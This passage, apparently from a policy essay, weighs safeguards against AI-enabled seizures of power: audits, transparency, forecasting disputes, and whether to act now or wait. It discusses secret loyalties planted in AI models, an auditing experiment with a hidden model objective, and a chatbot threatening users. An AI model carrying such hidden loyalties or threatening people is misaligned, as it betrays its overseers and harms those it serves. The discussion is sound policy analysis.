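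| Audits for secret loyalties | find sabotage and accidental faults | expert time, access to sensitive data | false reassurance | low-regret |
| Law-following AI | less help for ordinary crime | hard cases, needless refusals | enforces laws passed by a usurper | low-regret |
| Published rules against assisting power grabs | very little | refusals of ordinary political work | lets developers decide who is legitimate | low-regret |
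| Wider sharing of strong systems | competition, research, better defenses | misuse by criminals and terrorists | arms some plotters | depends on the capability |
| Limits on centralized projects | competition, no single point of failure | weaker security, duplicated work | racing between projects | depends on other AI risks |
| Slowing development | more time to prepare for other risks | delayed benefits | less careful rivals catch up | needs an estimate of some risk |

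Whistleblower protection has the fewest downsides if the risk is negligible, because secure reporting channels and a ban on retaliation are useful in any large company. These measures may become less effective against a seizure, however, because a company that replaces its staff with AI will have fewer people who could report anything. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems should alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. That would be riskier, since a system that raised false alarms would quickly lose its users' trust.

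Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to disclose what their systems can do, including systems that only their own staff use. Companies would also disclose who uses the systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. If publication would be dangerous, they would instead inform employees, officials, expert bodies and legislators from all the major parties. Governments need many of the same facts to prepare for cyberattacks. Detailed records of internal use are harder to justify on those grounds, although a plot inside a company would be most likely to show up in them.

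Security raises a similar problem. A company can assign the stages of training to different teams and have several people review all the code, which makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model. It can also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which would reveal any later change. These steps also protect against foreign spies. But Davidson and colleagues see senior executives as the greatest threat, and an ordinary security department has little reason to restrict its own chief executive. An executive plotting to seize power can even use security as a reason to keep the best systems from everyone else.

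Audits for secret loyalties would have some use even without domestic plotters, because they could also find a flaw that a foreign government had planted. But they need deep access to be worth much. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. Every team with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors might therefore need the training data, the code and its change history, all of which companies guard closely.

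AI that follows the law is useful every day, because it won't help with fraud or illegal hacking. It is less reliable against an executive coup, in which the leader changes the laws, and planting a secret loyalty in an AI system may not be illegal. An explicit rule against helping people seize power fills some of these gaps. Such a rule achieves almost nothing if nobody ever attempts a seizure, but it is very easy to write. It is harder to enforce, because a plotter might ask for lobbying advice or a search for software vulnerabilities, which many people need for legitimate reasons, and the pattern may become visible only over many conversations.

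Wider sharing has to be judged separately for each AI capability. Davidson and colleagues would give the public broad access to AI that is good at strategy, so that no one group has a decisive advantage. They would give cyber capabilities first to people who protect critical systems. They would not share military capabilities widely, and would have several government bodies oversee them. This is more defensible than a general rule of openness because the harm from misuse differs so much between capabilities.

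Limits on centralized projects conflict directly with other aims. A single national AI project would have no domestic competitor whose systems could check its own, so a secret loyalty might spread through the whole government. But it might reduce racing, invest more in safety and keep its models more secure from foreign hackers. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, preferred an arrangement based on the satellite organization Intelsat, in which an international body would give contracts to several competing developers. This might keep some of the benefits of central oversight without creating a single point of failure.

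Slowing AI development is the hardest safeguard to justify with a no-regret argument. Suppose a delay forgoes 50 units of benefits and removes 20% of the risk of seizure. Its break-even probability is 50 / 200 = 25%, well above the upper end of the range. Other AI risks could still make a delay worthwhile, but that depends on how large they are.

Hadshar favors measures beyond this list that help people understand what is happening, such as AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts, and access for legislators, judges and investigative journalists to the best AI systems. These would be useful if power were becoming concentrated without any plot, and many would be useful even if power weren't becoming concentrated at all. She considers audits for secret loyalties helpful but narrower.

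### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that existing rules for AI behavior were not designed to prevent coups. Developers' published rules have since moved toward doing so. In its constitution of January 2026, which describes how it wants its AI model Claude to behave, Anthropic forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many people whose cooperation seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. But the constitution covers only the company's mainstream, general-access models, and a plotter inside a company might well use a different one.

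Since a 2025 revision, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values, including human agency. General values are harder to check than specific prohibitions, because outsiders can disagree about whether a particular answer violated a value.

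Published rules also show only what a company intends, not whether its models obey them under pressure or whether the company can make an exception for itself. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that several independent groups try to make the models break the rules, and that companies publish how often the models comply.

Existing laws require some of the same measures for different reasons. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally, and protects certain employees who report dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by AI without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, but it does not list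 a seizure of power by people. The European Union's AI Act sets transparency and safety duties for developers of powerful general-purpose models, but it exempts systems used solely for military or national security purposes, where an obedient AI workforce would be most dangerous.

There was less progress at the US federal level. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan noted that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, all of which had support from people with opposing views of AI.

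### Is anything left for the risk of seizure to justify?

A no-regret measure is, by definition, worth having for reasons other than the risk of seizure. Someone who supports whistleblower protection because it exposes fraud would still support it if the risk of a coup were zero. The no-regret argument therefore justifies some safeguards, but the risk of seizure plays no part in it.

Bundling a safeguard with ordinary measures can also make it look cheaper than it is. Suppose ordinary audits of military software cost 0.6 units and find faults worth 1 unit. Extending them to look for deliberately hidden loyalties costs another 0.4 units, finds further ordinary faults worth only 0.05 units, and removes 15% of the risk of a seizure. The package delivers 1.05 units of ordinary benefits for 1 unit, so it seems worth having even if the risk is negligible. But a government that considered the risk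 negligible would do better to buy only the ordinary audits, which would leave it 0.4 units better off, compared with 0.05 units for the package.

The extension, which covers the part of the audits specifically about seizures, has to be judged separately. Its break-even probability is (0.4 − 0.05) / (0.15 × 1,000), or about 1 in 430. That is well inside the disputed range, so the no-regret argument is not enough to justify the extension. The dispute is still easier to resolve if an audit office already exists, because the extension would cost far more if the government had to build one from nothing.

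This suggests using the risk of seizure more modestly, to shape measures that people already want for other reasons. If a company already logs how its staff use its models, logging the chief executive's use as well costs little money. If a law already requires reports on dangerous capabilities, sending them to the opposition as well as the president also costs little. These additions would hardly help prevent theft or accidents, but they could matter a great deal if the executive or the president were plotting to seize power. Someone who put the risk at only 1 in 1,000 could reasonably support them.

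The argument gives limited support to the claim that society should do more. Several measures in the table are missing or incomplete, so there is useful work to do, but much of it would fall to people who work on corruption, cybersecurity or product safety. The argument is not a reason to put the risk of power seizure ahead of other AI risks.

### If these measures are nearly free, why are they missing?

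When a measure seems to have only benefits but nobody has adopted it, an economist might suspect a hidden downside. The Inland Empire study gives this some support. Expanding local water supplies early would have made the agency less vulnerable to drought and saved it money, because imported water was expected to cost more. But RAND warned that acting so fast might use up too much staff time and political goodwill, which the model left out.

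AI companies face similar burdens. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that many security measures would slow down researchers, and that detailed logs could expose a company to legal risk because a court might demand them as evidence. They think it is important to develop less burdensome versions, partly because a leader would find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that slows nobody down.

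A safeguard can be worthwhile for society but not for whoever has to pay for it. If a company spends a million dollars on audits, most of the protection goes to people outside the company. It may therefore refuse even if the audits are clearly worthwhile overall, just as factories tend to pollute too much without environmental laws. Some safeguards also restrict the people who would have to adopt them. A chief executive with no wish to seize power may still dislike needing a colleague's permission to use the company's best model.

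Kapoor and Narayanan offer another explanation for the lack of government action. Resilience requires legislators to pass laws and provide funding, and many agencies to cooperate. In the United States, decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made this difficult. Restrictions on AI companies look more attractive because the president can often impose them alone and the companies bear most of the burden. If this is right, the easiest measures to adopt may be the ones that give the executive more power, which is counterproductive if the aim is to prevent an executive coup.

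If a company would benefit from a security measure and still hasn't adopted it, the measure probably has drawbacks that outsiders have overlooked. But when the benefits would go to the public, we can infer little from the company's inaction about whether the measure is worthwhile.

### When a safeguard moves the danger

Hadshar worries that measures aimed specifically at power grabs could shift the danger from one group to another instead of reducing it. Suppose government oversight of AI companies makes a seizure by a company 40% less likely and a seizure by officials 10% more likely. With those figures, oversight reduces the total risk only if companies account for more than a fifth of it. If companies and officials each account for half, the total falls by 15%, but if companies account for only a tenth, it rises by 5%.

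Whether to support the oversight depends on who is most likely to attempt a seizure, not on the size of the total risk. Even someone certain that the chance of a seizure was 10% would need to know this before deciding. The forecaster nonplus assigned most of the risk to routes involving a head of government, and so would have reason to oppose the oversight. Kapoor and Narayanan are also wary of government control over AI, and their concerning examples include the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

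The best reply is to divide oversight among several institutions. Davidson and colleagues would give information and authority to courts, independent auditors and legislators from several parties, as well as to the executive branch. They also favor contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects. If this design raised the risk from officials by only 2%, it would still reduce the overall risk as long as companies accounted for more than about 5% of it. Legislators can be corrupt or loyal to the president, so the design could fail, but a plotter would have to win over more people.

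Publicity about the risk could also do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that it might give ambitious people ideas or provoke opposition from those who hope to gain power. It could also start a scramble, in which people with no wish to rule try to seize power because they believe someone else is about to. Constantly discussing the danger without doing anything about it might therefore leave a country worse off than never discussing it.

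80,000 Hours suggests using less inflammatory language and working on measures that a plotter would find hard to use, such as audits and transparency, rather than describing in detail how a seizure could succeed. This advice is sensible, but anyone who wants public support for a safeguard has to explain what it is for. No-regret measures are easier to explain safely because they have other uses. A legislature can adopt whistleblower protection as a remedy for fraud, for example, without describing how to stage a coup. Visible safeguards might also reduce the pressure to race for power, since people have less reason to strike first if they can see that their rivals are constrained too.

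Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful plotter might remove the safeguards, but they note that some are hard for one person to undo. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and legislators who have been receiving reports will object if the reports stop. They also argue that many potential plotters are opportunists who would consider seizing power only if they had an easy chance. For example, a leader might never think of a coup until an unrestricted AI system pointed out that it was the best way to achieve the leader's goals. Restricting access to such systems could prevent that attempt, even if a determined leader could have found a way around the restriction. Nobody knows what share of potential plotters are opportunists, and the argument applies much less to a president who has already decided to stay in office illegally.

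## May governments act on a probability they cannot justify?

A government that forces companies to accept audits because of a guess about the chance of a power seizure has to give reasons to people who don't share that guess, unlike a donor who funds audits and risks only their own money. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no existing estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is good enough to justify such a policy. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of forecasts, but not to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts.

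Their objection relies on public justification, the idea that a state may use its power only for reasons it can explain to the people it governs. In their words, it should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Good reasons matter more when a policy imposes large burdens and some people bear much more of them than others. For example, a ban on open AI models would hurt the people and companies that benefit from them, and they may not be willing to accept that harm to reduce a speculative risk.

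### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is accurate enough to set a price. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI has no comparable set of past cases. Past animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution don't help predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

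A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can then use physics, with some help from nuclear test data, to work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a similar theory of technology and politics from which to derive the probability of an AI-enabled power seizure.

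Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In the largest test of such judgements, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) spent months trying to change each other's minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them answered 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

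### Can a good record replace an explanation?

People trust some forecasters without hearing their reasons because their earlier forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't justify this trust for rare events, and they give a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better.

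Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the difference between the two forecasters. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the 1% floor matters for only one event in a hundred. Even for those events, it lowers the second forecaster's score by only about 0.01 points on average, so the average reduction over all events is on the order of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Luck makes scores vary far more than this. The number of forecasts needed to detect a difference d through such noise grows as 1/d², and 1/0.0001² is a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

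These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and nearly all the questions concern events that are not rare. If both answered the same questions, luck would cancel out wherever they agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. The second forecaster would expect ten of those thousand events to happen, but only about five would. A test designed to find systematic overestimates of rare events could succeed, although Narayanan and Kapoor call them undetectable.

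Researchers can already check forecasts on a large scale. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecasters had predicted, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

A harder problem is that skill at forecasting one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone with a good record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would not persuade anyone. A forecaster could correctly predict a thousand rare events next year and still know nothing about whether an AI company's chief executive could take over a state.

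Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates of rare risks. The logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so uncertain forecasters have a reason to report the mean of their beliefs instead of the lower median. With the even spread from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, they would report 1.4% instead of 0.32%. This is a fair warning about how to read such estimates, but decisions should use the mean anyway.

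### What forecasters have got wrong since 2022

So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

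Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if governments trusted either group, they should trust the forecasting specialists. These results weaken that advice for questions about AI, although the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so governments can't use the results to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

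AI has continued to progress faster than forecast. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Prize problems in September 2026.

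Experts who had seen much of this progress still expected too little. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Task length was measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

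Some forecasts of AI progress were close to the results, and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results on most of the benchmarks in its survey. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, AI 2027, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

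Narayanan and Kapoor gave several reasons to think that forecasters overestimate AI risk. For instance, people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. If this bias also affected forecasts of AI capabilities, those forecasts should have been too high, but most were too low. That slightly weakens the case for automatically discounting high estimates of AI risk. It does so only slightly because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve at mathematics and still overestimate how easily a president could get the army to adopt machines that obey only the president.

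AI systems could perhaps provide the missing probability, but there would be reasons to doubt it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but AI progress is an exception. Earlier in 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Citizens would also have good reason to distrust an AI system's estimate of how likely AI executives are to seize power if those executives controlled the system.

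### From extinction to power seizure

The argument from past cases works better for seizures of power than for extinction, because democracies have failed many times. Anyone can check the data behind Treisman's estimate of 1.2% over 30 years for the United States, so a government could defend that figure in public. But the decision about the audits also depended on how much AI changes the risk, and a government could not defend a figure for that.

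Some objections to extinction forecasts do not apply to forecasts of an AI-enabled power seizure. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize people who count every future life in the loss, as in Pascal's mugging, but the case for protecting one state's democracy does not depend on that count. People would also still be alive after a seizure to check the forecasts.

Laws against extinction from AI and laws against AI-enabled power seizures differ most in what the public has to believe. To support the first kind, citizens have to take seriously a danger that many reasonable people consider science fiction. Most citizens already believe that some people will abuse power if they can and that nobody should have it without checks, and the case for a law against power seizures can start from those beliefs.

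Democratic constitutions contain many rules that guard against abuses of power without relying on an estimate of their probability. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Its drafters feared what a ruler might do with a permanent army, but they didn't estimate the probability of a military dictatorship, and Congress doesn't need an estimate to keep the rule. The rule makes whoever commands the army return regularly to elected representatives for money. Audits of military AI could have a similar justification. Soldiers who might refuse an illegal order are a check on their commander, and audits would provide another check if machines replaced those soldiers. People who put the risk of a power seizure at 10% and people who put it at 0.01% can both accept that reason.

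This is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it has limits. The drafters knew a great deal about the history of kings and armies, so they had evidence even without a numerical probability. The principle that power needs checks also doesn't establish how much burden those checks should impose. A two-year limit on army funding is a small burden, whereas making Congress approve the army's budget every week would cause chaos. Rejecting weekly approval requires at least a rough judgement that the danger isn't great enough to justify it. Constitutional checks also mostly restrain officials, so a private company can reasonably ask why the state should treat it like a branch of government.

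### Does doubt favor doing nothing?

The risk isn't low just because nobody can justify a high estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Part of their reply is in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable rule about who has to give reasons, and it might justify leaving companies alone, but it isn't evidence about AI, so it can't justify telling the public that the danger is negligible.

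The burden of proof is also less one-sided for power seizures than for extinction. The presumption in favor of freedom protects people from arbitrary power, which a successful plotter would have. A president who replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI changes how the state controls its citizens, and cannot point to any agreed probability that the change is safe. The president should have to justify that change before anyone has to justify auditing it.

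Taken literally, the principle that governments should not act on beliefs reasonable people can reject would give the most confident sceptic a veto. Someone who reasonably puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 could block the audits, whereas the maximality rule would permit them without requiring them. Narayanan and Kapoor probably don't intend such a strict test for every policy, since they accept weaker justifications for lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption.

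Defenders of forecasting reply that governments can't avoid judging how likely things are. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but one that is vaguer and harder to check. Numerical forecasts also show how opinion changes as news arrives. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 70% about two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators still dismissed the possibility.

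That example shows that people can usefully forecast an unusual event, but those forecasters had a deadline about a year away and plenty of news to learn from. A 30-year forecast of an AI-enabled seizure of power mostly reflects its author's starting assumptions. It can still help a legislature if the author explains those assumptions, but a bare number may confuse people. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

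Another reader of their essay noticed a problem that even perfect forecasts wouldn't solve. To decide on a safeguard, a government needs to know the risk with it and the risk without it, but most forecasts of AI risk give a single number that already reflects how the forecaster expects people to respond. When Davidson explained his 10% estimate, one of his doubts was whether an executive would plant a secret loyalty before the world put checks in place. If an estimate is low because the forecaster expects checks, it can't be a reason to do without them. Alexander describes a test of whether AI can predict the effects of an action, which researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are running in the strategy game Freeciv. They chose a game because they can replay it with one thing changed and see what difference it makes.

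### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Bommasani, Arora, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, propose that governments should use scientific evidence and also help to produce it. They want policymakers to look for ways to get evidence faster when experts disagree about a risk. Beckwith (2025), in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, summarizes their observation that standards for credible evidence differ across areas of AI policy.

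In 2024 many of the same people had written that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that the available evidence is biased, in part because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Unprecedented dangers also leave no record until a disaster happens. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it.

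Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules will produce the missing evidence.

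Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Registration would include systems that a company uses only internally. Courts could also compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would discourage companies from treating the paperwork as a formality. Unless companies are required to document dangers, they have a reason not to, since a written warning can later help someone sue them. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures and the United States one.

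There is little left to dispute about process rules, since Bommasani and colleagues also want policies that generate evidence. The case for such rules is especially strong for seizures of power, because the plotters may control the evidence. An executive who has planted a secret loyalty in the company's AI systems can also decide what the company publishes about them. If the state had to prove a plot before it could demand any records, the executive could keep the proof hidden.

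However, Casper and colleagues dismiss the downside of registration too quickly, describing it as some unnecessary paperwork and calling it practically negligible. If only the executive branch held the register, a president who planned to stay in office illegally could use it to find the companies with the most useful systems. Giving the legislature and the courts the same information would reduce that danger.

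### Which safeguards need a public probability?

How much justification a government needs for a safeguard depends on whose freedom it limits and how heavily it burdens them. The table applies this test to the main proposals.

| Safeguard | Who bears the burden | What the government has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and shared control of the state's own AI | officials and taxpayers | that power needs checks, and that the cost is reasonable |
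| Conditions in contracts for government AI | companies that choose to sell to the state | that power needs checks, and that the cost is reasonable |
| Whistleblower protection and incident reports | AI companies | the ordinary benefits, such as exposing fraud and faults |
| Searches for secret loyalties in private systems, and logs of executives' use | AI companies | that the risk is above a stated threshold |
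| Limits on open models, or slower development | developers, users and the wider public | a probability, the reasons for it, and the effect of the measure |

The state needs the least justification for rules about its own AI, since no official has a right to an army or a civil service that nobody else can inspect. Conditions in government contracts are almost as easy to defend, because a company that dislikes them can decline the contract. The company is less free to decline if the government is the only large customer or threatens to punish it for refusing.

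Searches for secret loyalties in private systems are harder to justify, but the government could publish a break-even probability instead of an estimate of the risk. In the earlier example, extending audits of military software to look for secret loyalties broke even at a probability of about 1 in 430. If searching a private company's systems had the same costs and effects, the government could publish the figures and ask legislators whether they were confident that the risk was below 1 in 430. Some would be and could vote against the search, but the others could vote for it without accepting Davidson's 10% or any other forecaster's number.

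Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against slowing AI development. The delay in the earlier example broke even only at a 25% chance of a seizure of power. A government seeking such a delay to prevent a seizure would have to defend a probability higher than any in the disputed range to people who would lose the technology's benefits in the meantime.

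## Would it be better to wait for evidence?

A government that isn't sure about a safeguard can wait to decide until it learns more about the risk. Waiting makes sense if useful evidence is likely to arrive in time and the safeguard would be hard to undo. It makes less sense if the harm would be irreversible.

### What information is worth

The *value of information* is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. It depends on whether the answer could change the choice. With the even spread of probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, a government should buy the audits, which cost 1 unit and prevent 2.9 units of harm on average. Suppose it could learn the true probability first. In 43% of cases, the probability would be above the break-even point of 1 in 200, and the government would still buy the audits. In the other 57%, it would skip them, saving 1 unit but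 losing the small amount of protection they offered. Learning the true probability is therefore worth about 0.42 units on average, so the government should not wait for it if the delay would cost more than that.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a choice in which waiting has an advantage. People who flood a valley for a reservoir can't get the valley back, but if they leave it alone this year, they can still flood it next year. Preserving it therefore has extra value if they may soon learn more about what it is worth. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, or often just option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, related the idea to the theory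 of business investment, in which a company may do well to postpone building a factory if it could never recover the cost.

The OECD points out that a policy's costs and benefits can both be irreversible. For audits, the irreversible harm would come mostly from doing nothing. A legislature can close an audit office within a year, but a country that loses its democracy may not get it back for generations. Other safeguards are harder to undo. Officials who receive new powers over AI companies may refuse to give them up, and if a pause in AI development delays the discovery of a treatment, ending the pause won't help the people who died waiting. The argument for waiting is stronger for these measures.

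A government can also adopt a partial safeguard. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some standard results about option value change when people can develop part of a site instead of having to choose all or none of it.

### How reliable would a warning have to be?

Suppose there are two periods. In the first, AI cannot yet replace soldiers and officials, so nobody can use it to seize power. In the second, the risk is 1.4%, the mean of the even spread. The audits cost 1 unit whenever the government buys them, and work equally well if it buys them before the danger arrives. If a seizure is going to happen, a warning sign appears in time with probability *w*, and there are no false alarms.

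Buying the audits now gives a net benefit of 2.9 − 1 = 1.9 units. A government that waits gets the 2.9 units of protection only if the sign appears, so its benefit is 2.9*w*. It pays for the audits so rarely that the average cost is only about 0.01 units. Waiting is better when 2.9*w* is more than 1.9, which means that *w* has to be above about 65%. In general, if the measure costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk p of losing L, waiting is better when

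w > 1 − C / (r × p × L).

The larger the risk, the more reliable the warning sign must be to justify waiting. The sign would have to arrive early enough 95% of the time if the risk is 10%, but only 17% of the time if it is 0.6%. Below the break-even point of 0.5%, any chance of a warning makes waiting the better choice. People who think the risk is low may therefore want to wait, and people who think it is high may want to act now, even if they agree on how likely a timely warning is.

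False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the sign also appeared in 30% of the cases in which no seizure was coming, the government would pay for many unnecessary audits, and waiting would be better only if *w* were above 76%. Starting late is a bigger problem. If auditors who began after the warning were only half as effective because they hadn't had time to learn how the systems worked, waiting would be worth at most about 1.4 units, even with a perfect warning, compared with 1.9 for acting now. If delay made the audits more than about a third less effective, acting now would be better at every *w*.

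### Robin Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that most work on AI risk comes too early. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he expects AI to develop as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers selling systems of similar ability. He expects these systems to improve gradually and people to deal with most problems as they appear. He argues that people have usually needed to know in detail how a system worked before they could control it. He also argues that if money is invested now instead of spent on analysis, it will pay for much more analysis later.

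In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an AI Impacts interview recorded in 2019, Hanson compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or invasions of privacy by the police. They would have known too little about either to help. He also worried that years of premature warnings would lead the public to dismiss the danger by the time it became acute.

The argument about investment depends heavily on the length of the wait. At a return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to $2.7 million in 20 years but to only $1.16 million in three. In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, so waiting looked very profitable. But he also said the right time to build up a field of research is just before people need it. Someone who accepts his reasoning and expects very capable AI within a few years should start building the field now.

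Hanson allowed an exception for AI that arrives suddenly and in one place, because people could influence it only before it arrived. If it were equally likely to arrive in any year, even an average wait of two centuries would mean a 0.5% chance that it arrives next year, which he thought high enough to justify some action. But he thought such an arrival was unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements.

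But the risk of a seizure could rise abruptly even if AI improves gradually. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that there would be a "phase shift" when AI can fully replace people in the army and government. A president could need soldiers almost as much as before while AI takes over most of their tasks, and then stop needing them once it takes over the last few.

Hanson also pointed out that companies and armies already face coups by their own managers and officers, and that the usual protections seem enough. He was writing about AI systems that stop obeying their owners, but his point could also apply to human plotters. The argument is stronger for companies than for states. Hanson relies partly on liability insurance to compensate bystanders, but the victims of a successful coup would have to sue in courts that the new rulers control. The usual protection against a military coup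 is that soldiers may refuse to take part, and AI could remove that protection.

### Why a warning might come too late

Safeguards take time to build. An audit office needs legal access to AI systems, trained staff, and methods that work on the latest models. Governments have been slow to adopt even simpler measures. The United States, for example, has not acted on transparency at the federal level.

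The danger could develop quickly. In July 2025, Davidson said he could not rule out a scenario in which AI automates AI research within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and a seizure follows a year after that. He didn't say this was the most likely outcome. But in this scenario, only two years would pass between automated research and the seizure. That is half a presidential term, so voters might have no chance to replace the president in between.

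A seizure might also be hard to reverse, because a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI might no longer need supporters who could revolt. If this raised the loss from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the chance of a timely warning would have to be at least 83%, instead of 65%, for waiting to be worthwhile.

Davidson expects the danger to pass eventually. If the AI systems in the army, the government and the economy were all built to preserve the balance of power, a coup would become almost impossible unless most people wanted one. In that case, the rules these systems follow when governments first adopt them matter a great deal, and a country that waits until its army already runs on AI may have missed its best chance to choose them.

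### What the pace of progress in 2026 shows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a government that waits a year will face AI that can complete tasks about ten times as long.

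The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their lengths. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as the exact length of a task, although some tasks had few attempts or no successful ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

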